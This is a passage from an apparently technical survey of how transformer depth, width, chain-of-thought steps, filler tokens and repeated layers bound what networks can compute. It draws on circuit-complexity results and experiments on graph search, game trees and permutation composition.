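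The cycle conjecture implies that narrow networks need at least on the order of log N layers for parallelizable problems, even with padding tokens. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues did not determine the minimum depth for search problems at small width, or whether padding tokens could replace the extra width. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that padding tokens can replace it for reachability, at least when the input is a full table of node pairs.

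### More layers or wider layers

Transformers of fixed depth remain within TC0 even with polynomial width, and Merrill and Sabharwal showed that this is still true with polynomially many padding tokens. If TC0 is smaller than NL, a fixed-depth transformer therefore needs more than polynomial width to find paths in graphs of every size. If depth can grow instead, a few extra layers are enough each time the graph doubles in size.

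They compared the two resources by training transformers on the five-cup problem, restricted to rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Merging the rearrangements in pairs is the counterpart of path doubling here. For each network they recorded n, the longest list on which it was still at least 95 per cent accurate. They fitted one formula to networks of width 512 with d layers, and another to six-layer networks of width w:

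d = 4.8 log n − 15.8
n = 7.2 log w − 41.7.

By both formulas, a network with six layers and width 512 can handle about 23 rearrangements. Doubling the width adds about seven, while using 24 layers raises the total to about 310. The networks needed nearly five more layers for each doubling of the list, compared with four in Merrill and Sabharwal's best construction. These are fits to a few network sizes on one task, but they are consistent with the theory that depth matters more than width.

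Yehudai and colleagues proved that two layers can distinguish one cycle from two if the width is proportional to the number of nodes. The graph has only as many edges as nodes, so one token can collect all the edges and solve the problem alone. The cycle conjecture therefore doesn't apply to networks wide enough to gather the whole graph in one token. For graphs with many more edges, Yehudai and colleagues sketch a similar method that randomly compresses the graph, needs only slightly more width and succeeds with high probability.

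Their result does not conflict with the TC0 theorem, because they assume, as do both papers led by Sanford, that the small network that processes each token separately can compute any function. "Two layers" then means two rounds of attention, and the steps of the graph algorithm take place inside the small network. In a real transformer this network usually has only one hidden layer, which leaves little room for a long serial computation. A claim about "constant depth" can therefore be true under their assumption but probably false under the TC0 theorem's model.

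Width can also be the bottleneck at any depth. Yehudai and colleagues studied the problem of finding two nodes with edges in both directions between them, when each token starts with one node's list of edges. They proved, without relying on a conjecture, that the product of width, heads, bits per number and layers must grow at least in proportion to the number of nodes, n. If the width is only about √n, the number of layers must also be at least roughly √n. The problem involves no route longer than two edges, so the difficulty is moving enough information between tokens.

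### Depth-first search with lookahead

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Xutao Ma and Somayeh Sojoudi determine how far ahead a transformer can look when it also has to choose a move. Their theorems come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Their network carries out depth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph. From the current node, the search follows an outgoing edge to a node it has not visited. If there is none, it goes back to the node from which it first reached the current one. Each forward pass chooses one move, and the network outputs the node it moves to, so the text records the search so far.

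A single layer can do this only if it is very large. By the argument with Alice and Bob, the product of its number of heads, width and bits per number must grow at least as fast as the number of edges, which can be on the order of N² in a graph with N nodes.

With two layers, the product need only grow as N log N. The first layer copies information from each token to the next, so that the last token of each listed edge holds both of its nodes, and each token in the written search holds the current node and the previous one. The second layer has two heads. The forward head finds the edges that leave the current node, gives each destination a high score, and subtracts the nodes that the search has already visited. The backtracking head attends to all the moves into and out of the current node. Every completed trip to a child and back cancels out, leaving only the node the search first came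 from. This node gets a lower score, so it is chosen only when no unvisited child remains.

The saving concerns how much information one layer can deliver to one token. Ma and Sojoudi do not claim that the two-layer network has fewer parameters or runs faster. A width close to N is also hard to avoid, because the network has to distinguish 2^N possible sets of visited nodes.

Additional layers let the network look beyond the current node's children. With horizon L, it first considers the unvisited children from which the target is at most L − 1 edges away. If there are any, it moves to the first of them in a fixed order, and otherwise it follows the ordinary rule. Layer 1 again prepares the edges. Layer 2 stores, for both ends of every edge, which nodes lie within one step. Each middle layer then doubles this distance, and the final layer checks which children can reach the target. With k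 layers, k − 3 of them are left for doubling, so the horizon is

L = 1 + 2^(k−3).

| Layers | Lookahead horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 129 |
| 20 | 131,073 |

A network can therefore look ahead more steps in one pass than it has layers. A 20-layer network that follows one edge per layer can look at most 20 steps ahead, but path doubling avoids that limit if the input lists the whole graph and the network is wide enough to record what each node can reach. A chess network, by contrast, receives only the current position and has to generate later ones itself.

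Looking this far ahead also requires width and precision. The construction stores about 19 numbers per node of the graph at every token. For a graph of 130 nodes, the smallest on which a horizon of 129 makes a difference, this is about 2,500 numbers, a realistic width for a transformer. But the network counts walks instead of recording only whether one exists, and the counts grow very quickly as the distance doubles. By the bound in the proof, each count could need about 1,900 bits with ten layers, whereas real models often use 16 bits per number. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid such large numbers by storing only true or false for each pair, but their method needs a second layer per doubling and the n³ padding tokens.

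Ma and Sojoudi warn that checking whether a target is within reach does not always find a shortest path. Suppose edges lead from u to v, from u to the target and from v to the target, and v comes first in the fixed order. With a horizon of 2, both children of u pass the test, so the network moves to v and takes two steps to reach a target that was one step away. The test also measures distances in the original graph, so the route it detects may include nodes the search has already visited.

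Nor does a long horizon guarantee an efficient search. When the target lies beyond the horizon, the network can still enter a long dead end and have to come back. Ma and Sojoudi analysed a stronger rule, which always chooses the child with the shortest remaining unvisited route to a target within the horizon. They measured efficiency as the shortest distance to the target divided by the number of moves made. In the worst case, with n reachable nodes and n at least L + 2, this is

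(L + 1) / (2n − L − 3).

With 1,000 reachable nodes, a horizon of 1 gives 0.1 per cent and a horizon of 129 gives about 7 per cent. The paper does not prove that its transformer follows this stronger rule, so even the 7 per cent is not guaranteed for it.

Ma and Sojoudi's training result covers only the two-layer network without extra lookahead. They kept the first layer fixed and trained the part of the second that determines the attention scores. All the examples came from one small graph, with its nodes renamed in every possible way. In the part of the search used for training, the network visits the children of one node in turn and returns after each. They proved that, from suitable small starting weights, training drives the error towards zero on every graph with the same number of nodes, including graphs with cycles and dead ends that never appeared in training.

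In a test with 16 nodes on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs, the error fell at the predicted rates. But the fixed first layer and carefully chosen examples make this much easier than ordinary training, and the theorem does not show that training would produce the doubling layers. Other researchers have found small transformers that learned to merge paths in a similar way.

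## Why game trees are harder than paths

A traveller on one-way streets makes every choice, so a route exists if there is one good turn at each junction. In chess, the opponent makes every second choice, so a move is good only if every reply leaves the player another good move, and so on to the end of the lookahead. This alternation makes games harder than routes to search in a few layers, although over a handful of moves the number of positions is usually a tighter limit than the transformer's depth.

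### Minimax as a circuit

Minimax is the standard rule for evaluating a game by looking ahead. Suppose we want to know whether White can force a win within a certain number of half-moves (single moves by one player). On White's turn, the position is winning for White if at least one move leads to a position that is winning for White. On Black's turn, it is winning for White only if every move leads to such a position. Programs that use scores take the maximum on White's turns and the minimum on Black's. Asking whether White can secure at least a given score makes the problem a yes-or-no question again.

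The matching circuit has one input bit for each position at the end of the lookahead, an OR gate for each of White's decisions and an AND gate for each of Black's. Every half-move adds one level of gates. If every position has 30 legal moves, three half-moves (White, Black, White) lead to 27,000 final positions. The circuit has 900 OR gates for White's second move, 30 AND gates for Black's reply and one OR gate for White's first move.

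A circuit of depth two can check all routes of three streets, because the same traveller makes all the choices. In the game, White needs a strategy, which is a first move plus an answer to each of Black's 30 replies. A circuit could use one AND gate to check each strategy and one OR gate to join the results, which would reduce the depth from three to two. But White has 30^31 strategies, or about 6 × 10^45, so this circuit would need that many AND gates, while the three-level circuit has only 931 gates in total.

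Michael Sipser showed in 1983 that no arrangement of gates avoids this kind of growth, and Johan Håstad greatly strengthened the result in 1986. The Sipser functions are game trees with d half-moves in which the number of moves per position grows with the input. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with depth d can evaluate such a tree with fewer gates than the tree has final positions, but a circuit of depth d − 1 needs exponentially many.

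Håstad's proof uses the switching lemma. If most of the inputs are fixed at random, an OR of small ANDs is very likely to become simple enough to rewrite as an AND of small ORs. The new ANDs merge with the AND gates one level up, so the circuit loses a level. Håstad chose the random values so that the game tree also loses only one level each time. After enough rounds, a circuit shallower than the tree has become trivial, while the tree still has a level left. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), who review this work in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, add that Håstad and three colleagues later extended the hierarchy to average accuracy, showing that a circuit one level too shallow, and not exponentially large, does barely better than guessing on random inputs.

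The hierarchy also applies to constant-precision transformers, since AC0 circuits can simulate them layer by layer. The number of layers these transformers provably need grows slightly more slowly than log k for routes of k streets. For games, it grows in proportion to the number of half-moves, as long as the number of moves available in each position can grow too.

### Deep trees and counting gates

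Log-precision transformers can count, which undermines this argument. Eric Allender showed in 1989 that threshold circuits of depth three can compute everything in AC0, with a size that grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. They can therefore evaluate a game tree with any fixed number of half-moves in three levels, at a size that Håstad's theorem rules out for circuits of AND and OR gates.

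Evaluating a game tree whose depth grows with the input, and which the input lists in full, is the same problem as evaluating a Boolean formula, which Samuel Buss proved in 1987 to be complete for NC1. A circuit of logarithmic depth can therefore evaluate even very lopsided trees. Suppose a game can last 1,024 half-moves, and at every turn one option ends it at once while the other continues. Working back from the end takes 1,024 steps, but a circuit can cut the line of play in the middle. The first half depends on the second only through one bit, which records whether the position at the cut is winning. The circuit evaluates the first half for both values of that bit while it works on the second half, and then selects the right result. Cutting each half again and again leaves about ten rounds of selection. This is the counterpart of path doubling, and it works for other shapes because every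 tree has a position that divides it into reasonably balanced parts.

So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no log-precision transformer of fixed depth can evaluate every listed game tree. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) examine what theorists can prove about this in *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, a paper on how students master concepts that have prerequisites. Their main example is a tree in which each node takes the majority of its three children. Such trees include game trees as a special case, because a majority gate computes the AND of two children if the third is always false, and their OR if the third is always true. Evaluating these majority trees is in NC1, but proving that it is outside TC0 would separate the two classes, which nobody has done.

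One unconditional lower bound applies to monotone threshold circuits, which have no NOT gates and no negative weights. For every t, monotone threshold circuits with t − 1 levels need exponential size to evaluate some alternating tree with t levels. Monotone circuits suit games in one respect, because improving a final position for White never turns a White win into a loss. But transformers use negative weights, and general threshold circuits can evaluate the same trees with much less depth.

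Krishnan and Mossel explain why a stronger result is hard to get. A ReLU unit, a common component of neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For a whole number z,

ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z)

is 1 if z is at least 0, and 0 if z is negative. Two such units can therefore imitate a threshold gate, and a network of them can imitate any threshold circuit at about twice the depth. A proof that some explicit yes-or-no problem needs ever more layers in networks of polynomial width and precision would thus place that problem outside TC0. For threshold circuits, the known separations stop at depth two versus depth three. Krishnan and Mossel do separate networks of every depth when the output must be an exact real number, but a shallow threshold circuit can approximate the same output very closely, and choosing a move requires no such exactness.

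Circuit theory advanced quickly in 2026 but did not settle this. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) describes how OpenAI improved on Håstad's four-decade-old bound for OR-AND-OR circuits, the three-half-move case. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) rederives a bound by Weis showing that general circuits for a specific problem must grow faster than n, which is still very far from ruling out circuits of every polynomial size. Aaronson wrote on 25 November, in the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt close, but even that proof would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1.

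Conjectures in this field can also turn out to be false. Many results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many small logical constraints at once, takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has refuted it with an algorithm that takes time 2^(O(n/√log n)) when the number of constraints is proportional to n. This has no direct bearing on TC0, but it is a reason to keep treating TC0 ≠ NC1 as an assumption.

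Training can fail long before any such limit matters. Liu and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on majority trees with three to six levels. Accuracy fell from 79.7 per cent on trees with 27 leaves to 68.4 per cent on trees with 729. A small network given only the proportion of leaves that were true scored 80.0 and 68.3 per cent, so the transformers had apparently learned to count leaves and ignore the tree. When training also rewarded correct values for the subtrees, accuracy was almost perfect with three and four levels. The transformers therefore had enough layers for trees of those sizes, but the original training signal had not led them to use the tree structure.

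### Maps and rules instead of trees

A game tree repeats a position every time a different order of moves leads to it. A more compact input lists each position once, with the moves available from it. Neil Jones and William Laaser showed in 1976 that deciding who wins a game given in this form is P-complete. Circuit evaluation can be translated into such a game. A standard rewriting first moves all NOT gates down to the circuit's inputs. The players then place a token on the output gate. White moves the token to one of the gate's inputs at an OR gate, and Black does so at an AND gate. White wins if the token ends on a circuit input that is true. White can force a win exactly when the circuit outputs true.

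Neither path doubling nor the cutting method is known to work here. For a single traveller, a summary of all journeys of eight streets is a list of start-end pairs. With two players, White can rarely force the game into one particular position, but can force it into a set of positions, and Black's choices determine which of them occurs. A summary therefore has to record which sets White can force from each start. A map of 100 positions has 10,000 start-end pairs but about 10^32 combinations of a start and a set. This problem doesn't arise in a tree, because each lower part hangs from a single position and passes up a single bit.

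Letting the number of layers grow as a fixed power of log n is not expected to help either. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) defines classes TC1, TC2 and so on, whose circuits may have depth proportional to log n, log² n and so on. Route-finding is in TC1, but games on a listed map are in none of these classes if P-complete problems are as serial as most theorists believe. The wide networks of Sanford and colleagues, which have about log N layers, can solve every problem that circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth log² N. Those problems include route-finding, but nobody has shown that they include these games.

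Chance makes planning harder, much as an opponent does. In a Markov decision process, each action leads to one of several states at random, and the planner looks for the actions with the best average result. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this problem is P-complete when the input lists all the states. They also found fast parallel algorithms for the version without randomness, so the difficulty comes from branching that the planner does not control. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, infer from the P-completeness result that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. That is reasonable for long plans with many uncertain outcomes, though the theorem does not establish how long a plan must be before the difficulty begins.

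In real games the input gives only the current position, and the player has to generate the other positions from the rules. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n × n board is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Their version has no fifty-move rule, so games can last exponentially long. EXPTIME is provably larger than P, so no transformer covered by the TC0 theorem can play this game perfectly on boards of every size. As with general planning, this result doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture, but we learn little from it about the effect of fixed depth, because no polynomial-time program can play the game perfectly either.

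| What the input lists | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full game tree, fixed number of half-moves | Can White force a win? | In AC0 |
| Full game tree, any depth | Can White force a win? | NC1-complete |
| Map with one traveller | Is there a route? | NL-complete |
| Map with two players | Can White force a win? | P-complete |
| One position on an n × n chessboard | Can White force a win? | EXPTIME-complete |

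### Six half-moves in one forward pass

These results still allow a network to look a fixed distance ahead. On an n × n board, the number of legal moves is at most some fixed power of n, so the number of sequences of six half-moves is too. A constant-depth circuit can work out the position after each sequence in parallel, apply any evaluation that is in TC0, and combine the values in six more levels. Sixty half-moves would also need only constant depth. Lookahead could fall outside TC0 only if it grows with the problem. For listed trees, such lookahead falls outside TC0 only if TC0 differs from NC1, which is unproved.

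A polynomial can still be far too large to build. The table assumes exactly 30 legal moves in every position.

| Half-moves | All final positions | Enough to prove a win | Enough for the exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 30 | 59 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 900 | 1,799 |
| 6 | 729 million | 27,000 | 53,999 |
| 8 | 656 billion | 810,000 | 1,619,999 |

The last two columns show ideal pruning. To prove that White can win in six half-moves, a program needs one good move at each of White's three turns but must consider all 30 replies at each of Black's, which gives 30³ = 27,000 final positions. Finding an exact score takes nearly twice as many positions, because the program must show both that White can get at least that score and that Black can prevent a higher one. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed this minimum in 1975 for alpha-beta search, the standard pruning method.

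We can estimate how much of this one forward pass could do by counting the multiplications in a hypothetical chess network. The network has 15 layers, 64 tokens and vectors of 1,000 numbers, and the small network at each token has 4,000 hidden units. Each layer has four attention tables of a million weights each, and two tables of four million each in the small network, which makes 180 million weights in all. If the chess network uses each weight once per token, one pass takes about 11.5 billion multiplications, and comparing the tokens with one another adds about one per cent.

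Dividing this budget among 729 million final positions leaves 16 multiplications to generate each position, evaluate it and pass the result back. The whole pass has only 3.84 million hidden units, or one for every 190 positions. Ideal pruning reduces the number of positions to 27,000, so each gets about 427,000 multiplications and 142 units, which could be enough for a crude evaluation. Exhaustive lookahead over four half-moves leaves about 14,000 multiplications and fewer than five units per position. These figures assume that the network does nothing else and divides its work perfectly.

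These figures are estimates for a design that treats each final position separately, and they are not lower bounds. Positions a few moves apart have most of their pieces in common, so a network could reuse much of the work. Different move orders can also lead to the same position. From the opening position of chess, there are about 119 million ways to play six half-moves, but they lead to only about 9.4 million different positions. A larger network could also do more multiplications per position. A language model with a trillion weights, each used once for the last token, would have almost 1,400 for each of 729 million positions, but two more half-moves would reduce that to 1.5.

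Ideal pruning is difficult in a forward pass because pruning is serial. Suppose alpha-beta search has found that White's first move guarantees a score of +1. It then tries White's second move and finds that one of Black's 30 replies holds White to −3. It can skip the other 29 replies only because it has already found a better move for White. A network that examines all of White's moves at the same time doesn't have the +1 when it starts, so it has to evaluate replies that a serial search would skip.

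The minimum also requires the search to try the best move first in every position, which amounts to knowing the answers beforehand. A network could instead search only the moves it judges promising. If it kept three in each position, six half-moves would lead to only 729 final positions, though missing one strong reply outside those three could change the result. But the network can't choose the three candidates for the second half-move until it has computed the position after the first. Six successive rounds of choosing in 15 layers would leave two and a half layers per round, and the network normally uses all 15 to rate the moves in a single position. Its judgement of which moves to search would therefore have to be much cruder than usual.

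### Results that a network can store

A network does not have to repeat a search whose result it has already learned. The extreme case is an endgame tablebase, a list of chess positions with few pieces and their correct results, which a program computes by working backwards from checkmate. In the Lomonosov tablebases, which cover all positions with up to seven pieces, the longest forced win takes 549 moves. A program can find even that result in one lookup, because the search was done years earlier. The tables occupy about 140 terabytes, while a network with 180 million 16-bit weights occupies 0.36 gigabytes.

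Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such tables from their definition of a network's depth by counting only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of weights.

A short rule can sometimes replace the table. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The game tree can be very deep, but one calculation determines the winner. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one below another, the player to move can force a win exactly when some column has an odd number of ones. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the rows are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column has a single one, so the first player wins by reducing the heap of 3 to 1. Threshold circuits can compute these parities in constant depth for any number of heaps. A depth limit on evaluating arbitrary game trees therefore doesn't limit how well a shallow network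 can play a particular game.

Chess has no known rule of this kind for the whole game, but training can produce an approximate substitute. Suppose a program searches four half-moves ahead and uses a network to evaluate the final positions. A second network then learns to predict the search's score from the starting position alone. When the program searches again with the second network, each evaluation already reflects four further half-moves, so the new score reflects eight. Searching with a third network trained on those scores extends this to 12, and after ten rounds the score reflects 40 half-moves, although every network has the same number of layers. AlphaZero's training has a similar effect because its network learns to predict the moves that the tree search preferred and the results of complete self-play games.

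This works only to the extent that the network can predict the verdicts, and errors in one round can pass into the next. A verdict that depends on the exact square of one pawn is harder to learn than one that follows from a familiar pattern, because similar-looking positions can have opposite results. When the network's predictions are right, stored and computed lookahead can add up. A network that computes three half-moves ahead and applies an evaluation learned from six-half-move searches may choose the same move as a nine-half-move search, but it still computes only three half-moves ahead.

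## What written steps, filler tokens and repeated layers add

A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out a long serial computation if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back in later passes. Suppose a language model reads a list of n rearrangements of five cups and has to report where the cups end up. With a chain of thought, it can write one token per rearrangement to record the arrangement reached so far. To produce the third token, the model uses attention to fetch the second token and the third rearrangement from the list. The small network at that position then looks up the result in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. Each pass does one lookup, so n passes cover the whole list.

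Writing a token is the only way a decoder can return a result from its last layer to its first. Later tokens can attend to the vectors of earlier ones, but layer 6 of a later token can use only what layer 5 produced for the earlier tokens. A result passed through these vectors therefore moves up one layer at a time and can go no further than the last, however many tokens there are. If the model writes the result as a token, it becomes input to layer 1 in the next pass, and every layer can process it. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero.

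### How much a chain of each length adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. Each token records what the machine wrote on its tape and which way it moved. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the network adds up all the moves so far and attends to the most recent earlier step at that position.

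The adding takes a trick, because attention computes averages. After i steps it gives x/i instead of the place x, and the divisor changes with every step. Merrill and Sabharwal use layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed length. The vector

(x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i)

points in the same direction for every i, so after rescaling, two steps at the same place have identical vectors and attention can match them.

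They also proved upper bounds on what written steps can add. An ordinary computer can reproduce t written steps on an input of length n with memory proportional to t + log n, or in time proportional to t² + n², up to logarithmic factors. Together, these results describe how a transformer's computing power grows with the number of steps it writes.

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
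|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L |
| Proportional to n | Every regular language, including the five-cup problem |
| Proportional to n² | Also route-finding on one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

L is the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to log n and no guessing. It lies between NC1 and NL. If L is smaller than NL, logarithmically many steps are too few for the route problem. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading them from left to right. For the five-cup problem, the states are the 120 arrangements.

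Li and colleagues place transformers that write only logarithmically many steps even lower, within TC0, if they use fixed-point numbers of log precision. A chain of log₂ n tokens, each either 0 or 1, has only n possible versions, so a circuit can examine all of them at once. It checks whether every token in each version is the one the model would have written, then outputs the answer from the only version that passes. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem on which so few steps would help.

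P, the highest of these classes, includes solving games whose positions and moves are all listed, a problem with no known method that takes few serial rounds. A model with a polynomial number of steps can work backwards from the final positions, writing down the result for each position in turn. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions assume a slightly idealised transformer, in which attention averages only the positions with the highest score and layer normalisation can act on a chosen part of a vector. Their upper limits do not depend on these assumptions.

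Li and colleagues reached a similar result with circuits of two-input gates. Their transformer writes the value of one gate per token. The vector that encodes each position also specifies the next gate's type and the two earlier tokens that supply its inputs. Attention fetches those two values and the small network combines them. Checking whether a player with two moves has a safe one takes a circuit of five gates, and therefore five tokens. In general, a transformer that writes T steps can simulate any circuit of size T, whatever its depth, even at constant precision.

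In these experiments, writing out steps helped most when shallow networks worked on the tasks thought to be serial: the five-cup problem, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation. Networks that received the partial results only as training labels did much worse, so the labels alone do not explain the gain.

### How short a chain can be

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, by Alireza Amiri and colleagues, gives minimum chain-of-thought lengths for transformers in which each attention head attends to a single position. To compute the parity of N bits, such a transformer needs a chain of thought whose length grows in proportion to N. It can meet this bound by writing the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on.

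The proof fixes some of the input bits so that every vector computed from the input depends on only a constant number of the bits left free. Fixing a few more bits then determines the first token of the chain, fixing a few more determines the second, and so on. If the chain is much shorter than the input, this determines the whole chain and the answer while many bits are still free. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so the chain cannot be that short.

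Finding a median and multiplying two N-digit numbers also require at least about N steps in this model. For routes on one-way streets, the chain must be about as long as the list of streets written in binary. Breadth-first search, which explores a map in order of distance from the start, achieves this length. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on maps of 5 to 35 junctions. The networks were always right with a written breadth-first search, but did no better than chance without it, except on very small maps.

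These bounds apply to the hardest inputs. They may not hold for ordinary attention, which can average over many positions and could in principle compute parity without a chain. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could learn to solve their tasks with a much shorter chain. Some shortening is possible in practice, since their networks still learned parity on up to 500 bits when writing only every third partial result.

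### Filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer, do not depend on earlier output, unlike the steps in a chain of thought. The network can therefore process all of them in the same pass as the question. A thousand dots give it a thousand more positions to compute in, but no additional layers.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that transformers of fixed depth can solve every problem in TC0 when given polynomially many filler tokens. Even with these tokens, such transformers cannot solve problems outside TC0.

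The proof assigns one combination of values to each filler token. For example, to look for a route of exactly three streets on a map of 100 junctions, 10,000 filler tokens can each check one pair of intermediate junctions, and a later layer can detect whether any check succeeded. A question with k unknowns, each with n possible values, takes n^k tokens, and a more deeply nested question takes more layers. Filler tokens thus allow the same brute-force search over a fixed number of steps as constant-depth circuits, and the number of tokens needed grows as steeply as the size of those circuits.

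In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) construct a transformer in which each filler token represents one gate or wire of a circuit, and two layers again evaluate each level of gates. At constant precision, transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in AC0. Without filler tokens they cannot solve all of these problems, at least if the network may differ for each input length, because n positions allow only a limited amount of work.

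Filler cannot replace layers, either. London and Kanade show that, at constant precision, no polynomial amount of filler lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve every problem that deeper transformers can. Svete and colleagues found that, apart from depth and precision, most architectural details barely affect which problems transformers with filler can solve.

It is less clear whether networks learn to use this additional capacity in training. London and Kanade's two-layer decoders learned parity with filler tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them. Amiri and colleagues found that filler dots helped far less than written partial results, even when there were many more dots than input bits. In *Ceiling of a Task*, networks trained with filler tokens and only the final answer as a target scored 66 per cent on the parity of 8 bits and 50 per cent, no better than guessing,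 on longer inputs.

### Repeated layers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. This adds serial steps without adding weights, and the number of repetitions can grow with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens to increase the size of the computation and about (log n)^d loops to increase its depth can solve exactly the problems in TC^d, the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits with depth proportional to (log n)^d.

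Even d = 1, where the number of loops is proportional to log n, greatly increases the search a transformer can do. It can then find routes on maps of every size and evaluate any game tree that the input lists in full. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that these loops are enough for every regular language, even without filler tokens. Probably no fixed d is enough to solve games played on a map listed in the input. A transformer can solve those games with written steps, but it loses most of its parallelism.

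*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares loops with written steps. A written step produces one token and can evaluate one gate of a circuit, so the number of steps needed grows with the circuit's size. A loop updates every position and can evaluate a whole level of the circuit, so the number of loops grows with its depth. The circuit for 30 moves with 30 replies to each has 61 gates and depth three, so it takes on the order of 61 written steps or about three loops.

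Loops may therefore add more power than the same number of written steps. A transformer with (log n)^k loops and vectors of polynomial length can solve every problem in TC^k. With (log n)^k written steps instead, it cannot get beyond TC^(k−1), because a circuit can compress each run of log n consecutive steps into constant depth by examining all possible chains at once. Loops are strictly more powerful if the two classes differ, which nobody has proved.

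Xu and Sato also trained both kinds of network. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing 64 permutations | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Finding whether a route exists, 32 junctions | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 82.5 |
| Edits needed to turn one string into another | 72.9 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 94.8 |

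Six loops were also enough to solve the permutation task perfectly, and combining 64 permutations in pairs takes exactly six doublings. But a loop does far more arithmetic than a written step, because it recomputes the vectors at every position, while a model that writes a token computes only the new position and keeps the old vectors in memory. Xu and Sato argue that a loop and a written step take about as long as each other on parallel hardware.

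A looped model can also imitate a chain of thought. In its theoretical part, *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* has the model update only one position per loop.

The construction in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) needs no more loops than the chain has tokens, but it covers only deterministic chains. Xu and Sato show that randomness can give written steps an advantage over loops. A model that picks its tokens at random can write out many random trials and average them, for example to estimate how many solutions a logical formula has. In their analysis, a looped model draws no random numbers until it outputs a token, so it cannot run these trials. The advantage depends on the unproved assumption that randomness helps with such estimates.

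Another design feeds the network's final vector back in as the next input, in place of a token. In Xu and Sato's analysis, this design has the same power as looping for yes-or-no problems. Both designs add serial steps without producing readable text.

### Accuracy without the chain

The theorems so far concern getting every input right. In *Ceiling of a Task*, Jiashu He, Jinxuan Fan and colleagues study how often a transformer can be right without its chain of thought. They define the ceiling of a task as the highest accuracy that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can reach on inputs from a given distribution. The limits on depth and size must stay fixed as the inputs grow, because otherwise a lookup table could reach 100 per cent at any one length. A transformer that runs a constant number of times is such a circuit, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, however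 it is trained.

They derive three theorems from this. One, the Necessity theorem, covers replacing a finished chain of thought with dots, random tokens or a copy of the question. The answer then depends only on the question and one forward pass, so accuracy falls to or below the ceiling.

The Depth theorem shows that writing a successful chain takes a number of dependent steps that grows with the input. If a constant-depth computation could produce nearly the same chains as the model, the model could read those instead and score almost as well. But a model that reads chains produced this way cannot score above the ceiling. So if a model scores 40 percentage points above the ceiling, the chains from any constant-depth computation must differ from the model's own by at least 0.4, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means distributions with no chain in common. The theorem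 does not establish how fast the number of steps must grow, but He, Fan and colleagues conjecture that the five-cup problem needs a chain of at least about n / log n tokens.

The Locality theorem shows that a constant-depth circuit can read the answer from the question and the finished chain, because the model needs only one more pass to do so. The serial work that lets a model exceed the limit of a single pass therefore happens while it writes the chain. None of the theorems requires the chain to be truthful or understandable to a person.

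If TC0 differs from NC1, the ceiling on accuracy for random lists of cup rearrangements is 1/60, whether all 120 rearrangements can occur or only the 60 even ones. With all 120, this is twice the rate of guessing, because a circuit can count the odd rearrangements to find out whether the result is odd or even, which rules out half the candidates. With only the even ones, counting doesn't help, and the ceiling is the same as guessing.

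The proof for the even rearrangements turns any list into a random one. It inserts a random rearrangement and its reverse, which cancel out, between each pair of neighbours, and adds another random rearrangement at each end. Merging each original entry with the additions on either side gives a completely random list, and the answer to the original can be worked out from the answer to this one. If a circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random lists, running it on many randomized copies and comparing the results would solve every list, which would put the five-cup problem in TC0.

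He, Fan and colleagues trained small decoders on the even rearrangements. Networks with a chain were always right on lists of length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing. They also trained networks without a chain to give the correct running product at every position, and recorded how far into the list each network stayed at least 90 per cent accurate.

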